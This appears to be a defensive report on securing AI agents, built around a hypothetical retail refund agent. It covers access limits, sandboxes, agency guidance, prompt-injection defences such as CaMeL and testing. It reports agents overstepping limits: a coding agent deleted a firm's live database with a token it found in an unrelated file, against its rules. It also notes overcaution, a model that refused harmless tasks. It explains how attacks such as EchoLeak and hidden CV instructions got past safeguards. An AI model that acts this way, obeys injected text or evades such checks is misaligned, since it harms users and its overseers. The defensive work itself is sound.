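The ICO opened a call for evidence on these problems on 8 October 2026. The call closed on 20 November and will inform the statutory code, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The ICO made 30 requests across six themes, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). In one, it asks how logging can support lawful decisions that an agent reaches in several stages. In another, it asks for real examples of organisations judging whether a new use of data fits the original purpose. The ICO acknowledged that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges" and that organisations would also need technical solutions.

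## Limiting the data and systems an agent can reach

Least privilege means giving an AI agent only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Human reviewers miss mistakes, but an order system set up to block access to a record will do so consistently. Many UK firms told KPMG that they restrict agents' access to sensitive data. How much this protects them depends on whether software enforces the restriction or it is only a written rule.

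### Why an employee's login gives an agent too much

The quickest way to set up the refund agent is to let it use a refund clerk's login. Suppose the retailer has 200,000 customers. The clerk's login opens all their records, because she might need any of them. It also lets her change delivery addresses and export customer lists. She uses little of this access on a normal day, and she would hesitate before exporting a list. The agent needs only one customer's order at a time, but with her login it can reach every other customer's records if it misunderstands a request.

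Sharing a login also makes the records less useful. If the clerk's account opened a stranger's file, the retailer cannot tell from the log whether she or the agent did it. It also cannot disable the agent's access without locking her out.

People with little access can also exploit an agent by getting it to do things they are not allowed to do themselves, which security specialists call the "confused deputy" problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider had no authority to do so. Similarly, a customer who cannot open a stranger's order might get the refund agent to open it.

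### Why a permission is stronger than an instruction

The retailer could keep the clerk's login and tell the agent, in its prompt, to open only the order in question. The model would usually comply, but the instruction is one piece of text among many, and the model may misread it or put finishing the task first. During a long task, the software may also compress earlier text to save space and drop the instruction. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions, but also warns organisations not to rely on prompting alone.

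When permissions control an agent's access, the order system checks whether the agent may open a record before responding to its request. The model takes no part in this check, so its misunderstandings cannot change the result.

An agent that followed the instruction in 99.9% of cases would still break it ten times a month if it handled 10,000 requests, as often as the invented agent exposes another customer's data. Prompts remain useful for things that a permission cannot express, such as when to ask for a clearer photograph.

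### One refund request, layer by layer

Suppose the retailer handles the request about the broken kettle again, this time with eight layers of restriction.

The agent has its own account, which no employee or other agent uses, so the retailer can trace an action to that agent and switch it off alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a register of approved agents, so that systems can turn away any agent not on it. These measures also make impersonation harder.

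When the customer's message arrives, ordinary software matches her email address to her order and issues a credential, a digital pass that other systems check. The credential expires after 15 minutes, so anyone who steals it has little time to use it. If she sends her photograph the next morning, the software issues a new credential. Turner reports that the NCSC also suggests using a proxy, a program that passes the agent's requests to other systems and adds the credential to each one. The agent never receives the credential, so it cannot copy it into an email.

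The credential allows access to only one customer's record. If the agent searches for her surname and tries to open the other customer's file, the order system refuses the request, which blocks the leak described earlier. Ordinary software has to choose which order the credential covers, because an agent could choose the wrong customer's order and receive a valid credential for that customer's record. The order system also has to check every request. In one of the joint guidance's scenarios, a customer support agent relies on old permission decisions, and an attacker uses it to reach other agents that handle billing and refunds.

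Even the right record contains more than the agent needs, so the retailer masks some fields. The agent sees only the last four digits of the payment card, and a marker in place of the delivery address. If an email needs the address, the email system inserts it after the agent has written the text. Masking keeps these details out of the trace and away from the company that supplies the model, and helps the retailer meet its legal duty of data minimisation. Masking is much less effective on free text. If a customer writes "please send the new one to my sister at 12 Mill Lane", the software may not recognise the address.

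The agent has read-only access to orders, the returns policy and the courier's records. It can write only to the payment system, the email system and its own case notes. These limits stop it from deleting orders or changing addresses, but not from leaking data. Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that an agent can leak data without write access if it can see private information, read outside content and connect to the internet. For example, text hidden in a web page might trick the agent into adding private data to the next web address it visits.

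The payment system caps each refund at what the customer paid for the order, minus any earlier refunds, so the agent cannot pay £350 for a £35 kettle or refund the same kettle twice. A daily limit guards against a fault that repeats across many orders. If the agent normally pays out about £15,000 a day, a limit of £20,000 would stop such a fault on the day it began, though the retailer might already have lost much of the £20,000. Neither limit can detect a customer's false claim for a £35 refund.

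The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that controls which files, programs and networks it can reach. This stops it from finding passwords in unrelated files or sending data to an unknown website. Heaton sets out the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. The last column applies them to the refund agent.

| Level | What the agent can reach | What this means for refunds |
|---|---|---|
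| 1 | The whole internet | The agent could send a customer's details anywhere |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | It can check the courier's website but no other |
| 3 | Only the AI model's own service | The retailer has to bring courier data into the sandbox |
| 4 | Nothing outside the sandbox | The retailer also has to run the model itself |

Level 2 probably suits the retailer, because the agent needs only a few known destinations. The email system is on the approved list and could carry data out, so it still needs its own rule about who can receive messages.

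The last layer is staff approval for access to sensitive records. The account of the customer who fled a violent partner carries a safety note, so the order system withholds it until staff have reviewed the request. Approval has to come before the agent reads the record, because afterwards the information is in the trace and could end up in an email. If 50 requests a month involved such accounts, checking them would cost £100.

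The NCSC warns that agents could discover and exploit weaknesses in a sandbox, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that they work. Its advice followed an incident report from AISI, according to *Cyber roundup*, published by the accountancy body ICAEW. Nobody had restricted the agents' access to the open internet in that incident. ICAEW also reports that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A better response to a more capable agent would be to strengthen both human vigilance and technical barriers.

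### What the cyber security agencies advise

The joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, announced by the American cyber security agency CISA (2026), came out on 1 May 2026. It advises governments, critical infrastructure operators and businesses, but creates no legal duties.

The agencies recommend giving each agent access only to the resources and operations its task requires, only when it needs them, and replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the task is done. They want agents to obtain a fresh credential for each high-impact action, and to be unable to increase their own privileges or alter the logs. They advise organisations to start with little access and widen it as the agent proves reliable.

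The NCSC's summary, which New Business appears to reproduce, covers responsibility in more detail. Before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should decide who owns it, who approves its access and who can stop it. The NCSC also suggests asking whether a process needs AI at all. The retailer might find it cheaper to refund every damaged item under £10 automatically, without an agent.

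Turner writes that the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, is mainly for organisations building environments in which agents have significant autonomy. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace it and expects good practice to change as evidence accumulates.

The NCSC advises organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. They should then write down what it must never do, run it in a sandbox, block network connections by default, and give it a unique identity with credentials that last as short a time as is practical. They should not depend on a model's built-in safeguards, because people or agents may get around them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also recommends separating the agent from its supporting systems and from the model service where possible. Early trials could take place in office hours, when staff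 are available, before the agent works overnight.

A retailer that buys its agent cannot make all these choices itself. Heaton suggests asking the supplier which network level the agent uses, whose identity it acts under, what it logs and how to turn it off.

The May guidance limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, whereas the August advice also covers higher-risk uses, for which it recommends human oversight and technically enforced limits. The August advice is therefore more useful to a retailer whose agent already makes payments. However, one of the agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate, repeated its low-risk limit in August, in advice to individuals.

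The joint guidance illustrates its recommendations with invented scenarios but does not measure how much each recommendation reduces harm. Real incidents provide some evidence of which restrictions matter.

### How an agent deleted a company's live database

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

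The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full control of the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. In nine seconds, one command deleted the live database and the backups in the same volume.

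The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, Abdelwahab writes in the company's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

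One of the agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so on a literal reading the rule did not apply. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rules clearly did not prevent the deletion. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

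A token that allowed only changes to domains would have stopped the agent, because Railway's system would have refused the deletion. Crane says that Railway did not offer such tokens and that every token had full power. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens did exist, for a single workspace, project or environment, but that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The narrower tokens limited where someone could act, and Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for outside apps, so a token for the live project might still have allowed someone to delete the live database. A token restricted to staging would have protected that database, but nobody could have used it to manage the live domains.

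Other restrictions could also have helped.

| Restriction | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Separate identity for the agent | None by itself, because the agent used a token meant for another purpose |
| Short-lived credential | Prevents the deletion if the token had already expired |
| Isolated environment | Prevents it if the file containing the token is outside the sandbox |
| Approval gate on deletions | Prevents it if the approver notices that the volume holds live data |
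| Delayed deletion | Allows PocketOS to undo it |

Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when a customer used its dashboard, but not when a program sent the command directly, as the agent did. It has since added the delay to direct commands. An organisation that limits what its agent can do through one interface should check whether the agent can do the same thing another way.

Nobody could have noticed and stopped the command within nine seconds. Whitehouse of the NCSC has warned that relying only on detection after an incident "will not be enough" (UK Defence Journal, *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*).

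The PocketOS case is unusually well documented, but there have been others. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* describes a report that an agent disrupted a cost-tracking system at Amazon's cloud business for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon blamed a "misconfigured role", meaning a badly set permission, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool. This explanation is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it also supports checking permissions before an agent can use them. More recently, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television series (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

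### What restrictions cost

To restrict sensitive data, an organisation has to know where it is. The retailer's 200,000 customer accounts contain years of notes, some of which mention illnesses or violent partners. Suppose software searches the notes and flags 2% of the accounts, or 4,000. Checking these by hand at £2 each would cost £8,000. The software will miss some sensitive notes, and staff will add new ones, so the retailer would have to repeat the search.

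Engineers then have to build the permissions. If this takes 15 days at £400 a day, it will cost £6,000. Keeping them up to date might take half a day a month, or £200, because the retailer will change its systems and the agent's tasks. In another scenario from the joint guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments.

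Some legitimate tasks will fail because the agent cannot access the data it needs. A customer might ask about a kettle her husband bought through his own account, and the order system would block access to his order. If this happens in 3% of cases, staff will have to handle 300 requests a month, which will cost £1,200 at ten minutes and £4 each. The retailer could reduce the number by letting ordinary software release a second order when the customer supplies that order's number and postcode.

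The restrictions would cost £1,500 a month to run, including the £100 for checking sensitive accounts. That is £150 for each of the ten exposures they prevented. Holding emails that contain an unexpected address would cost £40 per exposure prevented, so it would be the better choice if unexpected addresses were the retailer's only worry.

The restrictions are easier to justify as protection against a much larger loss, such as an agent copying the whole customer database to an outside website, which the email rule would not stop. They would cost £32,000 in the first year, including £14,000 for setup, and £18,000 a year after that. If such a leak would cost the retailer £2 million, the restrictions would pay for themselves if they reduced the annual chance of a leak by 1.6 percentage points in the first year and 0.9 points in later years. The retailer cannot know that chance precisely, but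 it can reduce it cheaply by starting with the layers that need little upkeep, such as a separate identity for the agent and an approved list of destinations.

Tight restrictions can also push staff towards unapproved tools. A clerk with 300 extra cases to settle might paste customers' messages into a chatbot on her own phone, where none of the retailer's safeguards apply. Heaton recommends letting staff use AI tools that only make suggestions while controlling the ones that act. This would not protect the customers' data in the clerk's case, because a chatbot that only suggests a reply still receives their messages.

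The retailer could instead log every request its systems refuse and review the log with the clerks each week. If most refusals involve gifts or family accounts, it can add a narrow permission for those cases. It could also give clerks an approved assistant that works on masked records, so they have less reason to use their own.

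## Protecting agents from instructions hidden in what they read

Permissions limit what an AI agent can reach, but an outsider may still influence what it does within those limits through prompt injection. This happens when an agent reads text in an email, web page or document and wrongly treats it as an instruction. The defences that block nearly all of these attacks also tend to stop the agent from finishing some of its legitimate work, so an organisation has to decide how much of that work it will give up for more security.

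### Why a model confuses data with instructions

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model may follow that instruction. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing reliably marks the request as a command and the CV as material to assess.

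Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which let attackers type commands into web forms. Engineers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, and advises organisations to limit what a successful attack could do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

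Ordinary businesses also hide instructions for AI systems. Microsoft found 31 companies hiding them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, to make assistants remember the companies as trusted sources or recommend them first. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that, as a measure against abuse, Alibaba's cloud business sent agents prompts seeking local data. Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop.

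### The three conditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

The refund agent has all three, because it opens customer records, reads whatever customers write and sends emails.

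| Condition | How the retailer could remove or reduce it | What the retailer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Let the agent open only the order of the person who wrote | Automatic handling of gifts and family orders |
| Untrusted content | Replace free-text messages with a form offering fixed choices | Automatic handling of problems the form does not list |
| A way to send data out | Send replies only to the address on the order, and block other destinations | Replies to any other address |

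David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A customer is allowed to see her own order, so an agent reading her message is allowed to see it too. The retailer's single-order credential already works this way.

The rule is harder to apply when the agent reads text from several people. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a delivery note on the courier's website. The agent might read the note while it has open a customer's record that the note's writer has no right to see. Restricting replies to the address on the order would still stop the agent from emailing the customer's details to the writer.

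A dishonest customer who wants money only needs the agent to read his message and control a payment, rather than meet all three conditions. The cap on refunds limits his gain to what he might get by lying to a clerk, although he could try it on every order he places.

### The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An assistant can leak data even if it has no tool for sending messages. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee a single email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' account.

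The employee might later ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with internal documents. Instructions hidden in the email could then make Copilot's answer send private information to the attacker's server as soon as the answer appeared on her screen, without her clicking on it. Any data Copilot was using at that moment could leak, including the chat history and files it had fetched.

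Microsoft had a filter to detect injected instructions, a step that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites from which the page could load images. The researchers got past all three. The injected instructions were hard for the filter to detect because the email read like a request to the employee and did not mention AI.

Microsoft confirmed the flaw and rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Before the fix, as far as the researchers knew, customers could not have protected themselves by changing their settings.

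Reddy and Gujral also describe changes to Copilot that remove certain links and images from incoming content. Microsoft (2025) says it also closes known routes by which data could leave, and does not rely on blocking every injection. Closing a route removes the third of Willison's conditions, but the model can still treat data as an instruction.

### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The participants succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

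In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it caused harm and the agent's final message showed no sign of that harm. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contained a hidden instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, so they had an advantage over most real attackers. But real attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

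Repeated attack attempts are not fully independent. VentureBeat reported early 2026 figures for an Anthropic model that operated a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Independent attempts would have reached that level by the eighth, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time.

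Newer models resist hidden instructions much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external prompt injection benchmark.

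Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three. Attackers also change their methods once they learn what fails. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

Training can also make a model more useful, because an agent that ignores an attacker's instruction can finish its task. *Heads of Security* (2026) tested a training method called SecAlign on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, using the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates work such as banking and booking travel. The share of tasks completed rose from 36% to 64% with attacks present, and from 54% to 67% without them. The study's own method, which changes how the model directs its attention, raised both figures by less. On a harder benchmark, that method cut the share of tasks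 completed without attacks from 34% to 18%.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. The retailer cannot retrain a model it rents, but it can choose one that has done well in recent tests.

### Filtering and marking what the agent reads

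A filter inspects text before it reaches the agent and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Organisations can also mark outside text to show the model where it begins and ends. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, can put markers around the text, insert a symbol between the words or encode the whole passage.

Microsoft calls defences like these probabilistic, because they make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. Training is also probabilistic. A deterministic defence, such as the rule that the refund agent can reply only to the address on the order, guarantees that a particular attack will fail.

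Filters work badly when legitimate messages also contain instructions. Customers write to the retailer because they want something done, so a filter that blocked every request would block most of their messages. Blocking known attack phrases is also weak because, as David C points out, attackers can reword them endlessly.

Suppose 20 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly messages contain hidden instructions, and a filter catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless messages. Staff would have to check about 118 messages, which would cost £236, and two attacks would still get through. If the filter flagged 10% of harmless messages instead, checking would cost about £2,030 without catching any more attacks. A filter can therefore be a cheap extra protection if it raises few false alarms, but the retailer still needs to limit what the agent can do when an attack gets past the filter.

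### How CaMeL separates plans from untrusted text

CaMeL is a design that prevents untrusted text from adding actions to an agent's plan. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025, building on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. For a refund, the steps would be:

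1. A "privileged" model receives the retailer's instruction to settle the request, along with descriptions of the available tools. It never sees the customer's message.
2. This model writes a short program containing every step the agent may take, such as reading the message, fetching the order, comparing the claim with the policy, paying or refusing, and sending a reply.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. When a step requires understanding the customer's message, the software passes it to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return an answer such as "arrived broken".
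4. The software labels each piece of information with its source and who may see it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the software checks those labels against the retailer's security policy. For example, the policy might require the address for a reply to come from the order system.

If the message contains a hidden instruction to email another customer's details to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step for sending them and the quarantined model cannot add one.

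The message can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. It might trick the quarantined model into reporting damage that never happened, and the program would then pay the refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering". CaMeL therefore protects the retailer's data much better than it protects against false claims.

The design also takes work to set up, because the privileged model writes its program before it sees any results, so engineers must describe in advance what each tool returns. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies for judging each moment separately, which makes it harder to set rules about a whole sequence of actions. Using two models also takes longer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) estimates that reviewing ten emails could take more than ten seconds, which would matter in a live chat but not for refunds settled overnight.

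CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read the applicants' data, which contained a hidden instruction, and the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data to an outsider as well as the colleague. The researchers prevented this by making agents pass instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. A retailer that used one agent to read complaints and another to write replies would need the same separation.

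### What security costs in completed work

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks in the original 2025 tests, but those tasks suited a design that plans everything in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required an agent to change its plan along the way.

Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life. Each requires the agent to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction it finds along the way, such as an instruction to log in on a checkout page. The table shows results for several defences. All used OpenAI's GPT-4o except SecAlign, which used a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

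| Defence | Type | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filter | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| SecAlign | Trained model | 55% | 53% | 9% |
| DRIFT | Plan that software can revise | 30% | 27% | 1% |
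| CaMeL | Fixed plan | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o. PIGuard was almost as unhelpful because it did not distinguish useful instructions from hostile ones. PromptGuard2 worked well when there was no attack, but when there was one it discarded the whole document or message, including the information the agent needed.

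SecAlign offered the best balance in this test, but a 9% attack success rate would be alarming for an agent with access to a whole customer database. Its benefit is also hard to measure precisely because results depend heavily on how researchers set up the agent. Without SecAlign, Llama completed 10% of AgentDyn tasks in Li and colleagues' tests but 34% in *Heads of Security*.

Li and colleagues chose older models because developers had probably trained newer ones on the test's standard attack. They also chose tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle. Many refund requests follow a predictable course, so CaMeL should complete far more than 0% of them.

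Peters-Gill and colleagues published results for newer models in October 2026. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. In a test of attacks on teams of agents, CaMeL cut the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the version with separate channels cut it to zero.

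Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might work. Better models lose less work under CaMeL, but they also have less to gain from it. A model's own caution can also reduce the work it completes. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in the attack benchmark, perhaps because it identified the setting as a security test.

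These tests did not use CaMeL's security policies, the last of the five steps above. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%) with the policies switched on. Some tasks require an agent to use untrusted information in ways that a strict policy forbids, such as sending a message to an address it found on a web page. The study's own design, Randori, completed roughly twice as many tasks by letting programmers approve certain uses of untrusted information in advance, though this weakens security somewhat.

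If CaMeL reduced the share of requests the agent completed by 13.4 percentage points, the retailer's staff would have to settle another 1,340 cases a month. At £4 each, that would cost £5,360. With 20 attacks a month and a success rate of 1.5%, CaMeL would prevent about 0.3 successful attacks a month, at a cost of about £17,900 for each one prevented. If real attackers succeeded ten times as often as the benchmark's, that cost would fall to about £1,790.

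The refund agent can open only one customer's order and reply only to the address on it, so a successful attack would probably cost much less than either figure, and CaMeL would be hard to justify. CaMeL would make much more sense for an agent that could search all 200,000 customer records and send messages anywhere, since losing that database could cost £2 million.

An organisation that uses a strict design also has to decide how to handle the tasks its agent cannot complete. Passing them to a less protected agent would get some of them done, but an attacker could then reach that agent by writing a request too unusual for the strict one. The retailer should send those cases to its staff, or to an agent that can draft a reply but cannot open other customers' records or send anything itself.

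## Testing an agent before release and after each change

An evaluation runs an AI agent on tasks with known standards of success, so that an organisation can find faults before they affect customers. The UK Government's guidance on integrated agents calls for validation before an agent works with live data, especially for anything that sends data to other people, but lets each team choose how to do it.

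The retailer could turn past refund requests into test cases. The agent would attempt these on copied data, then work alongside staff without acting on requests, and then settle a few real ones. The retailer would repeat the tests whenever the model, prompt or tools changed.

### Building test cases from real work

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. The retailer can find these failures in its complaints and reversed refunds. A small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects.

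Suppose the retailer later expands its test set to 200 cases. It picks 120 of last year's ordinary requests at random and adds 50 awkward ones, such as a gift, an unreadable photograph or a third broken kettle in a month. The last 30 are cases that could cause serious harm, including customers who share a surname, accounts with a safety note and messages with hidden instructions. At 15 minutes a case, the set costs £1,200 to build. Picking all 200 at random would be quicker, but there would be an 82% chance that the set included no case in which the agent exposes another customer's data.

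Every test case needs a correct answer. A clerk's past decision may have been wrong, so a second clerk could decide each case again without seeing the first decision.

The test set also needs both claims the agent should pay and claims it should refuse. An agent that refused everyone could get full marks on a set containing only fraudulent claims. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found a similar flaw in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, because some of them required no change to the database. The retailer can check for this flaw by running a do-nothing agent through its own tests.

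Faulty tests can also make a good agent score badly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on one benchmark until an Anthropic researcher found errors in the tasks and the marking. After the company fixed these and gave the model less restrictive software to work with, the score rose to 95%. Somebody should therefore read the traces of failed runs before concluding that the agent is at fault.

Customers describe the same problem in different words, which can affect an agent more than a technical fault does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task and also tested them with reworded instructions and tools that sometimes failed. Most models coped well with the failing tools, but many did worse when the wording changed. In the customer service tasks, agents most often broke the rule requiring correct charges and refunds.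 The retailer could test its agent on several wordings of its most common requests and check the amount charged or refunded each time.

### Scoring the result and the route

In the kettle case, the result is a £35 refund to the right customer, and the route is everything the agent read, wrote and did to get there. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the two separately in 120 customer service tasks from regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Across 840 runs by seven models, 69% reached the right result, but only 14% also followed the required process. For example, an agent might file a bank dispute correctly without giving the customer a legally required notice.

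The 14% figure reflects strict marking, in which one missed requirement failed the whole run. Stronger models are also now available. Still, scoring the route the agent took as well as its result changed which models looked best. Two models tied at 77.5% on results, but one passed on both result and route in 22% of runs and the other in 13%.

Anthropic advises against tests that require an exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not expect. The retailer can instead check only rules that every acceptable route follows.

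| Check in the kettle case | Part scored | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| The right customer received £35 | Result | Software reads the payment record |
| The agent opened no other customer's record | Route | Software reads the order system's log |
| The agent opened the photograph before paying | Route | Software reads the trace |
| The email described the policy accurately | Route | An AI judge reads the email, and staff review some of its verdicts |

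An AI judge is a second model that marks the agent's work. Yu and colleagues compared their judge with an expert on 120 runs. When the judge failed a run's process, the expert agreed 95% of the time, but when it passed one, the expert agreed only 70% of the time. Agreement may be lower on new runs, because the researchers had used the same 120 runs to improve the judge. If the retailer's judge has the same weakness, staff should spend most of their review time on the runs it passes, starting with the 30 dangerous cases.

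Models that grade an agent's runs also need a specific list of what to check. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), five models graded runs without such a list, and four of them missed more than half of the failed runs.

### Repeated reliability

An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding in eight independent attempts in a row.

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced this measure for agents and called it pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is:

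C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose the agent succeeds in three of four attempts, and k is 2. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so the estimate is 50%.

Many customers send nearly the same refund request. If eight of them ask for a refund on a broken kettle in one month, and the agent handles that request correctly 90% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one customer gets the wrong answer.

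The measure also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task will pass about 43% of tasks eight times in a row. Another agent might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail the tenth, and so pass 90% of tasks eight times in a row. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the retailer can send the tenth kind of request to staff.

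In the original τ-bench tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on one attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). Agents have improved, but they still fail to repeat many of their successes. Barres and colleagues gave agents 100 tasks, each set in a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with other AI models playing the agent's co-workers. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 84% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 50% in all three.

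In one task, the agent had to reschedule television programmes. In two of its three runs, it offered an advertiser a new slot that the sales manager had not yet approved. In one of those runs, it corrected the mistake, but the advertiser had already received the offer.

The researchers chose tasks that at least one model had failed during development, so the agent would probably do better on a typical day's work. It succeeded in 68% of single runs. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, it would have solved only 32% of them in every run. It actually solved 50% in every run, so it was much more reliable on some tasks than on others. The retailer can look for the same pattern by listing the requests its agent settles correctly in all eight attempts.

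### Setting a pass mark

The retailer should set its pass marks before it sees any results, because it is tempting to lower them for an agent that has almost passed. It might require no failures in eight attempts at each of the 30 dangerous cases, and no more than two wrong refunds in a single run of the 120 ordinary ones. If each run cost 10p (an invented figure), eight attempts at all 200 cases would cost £160.

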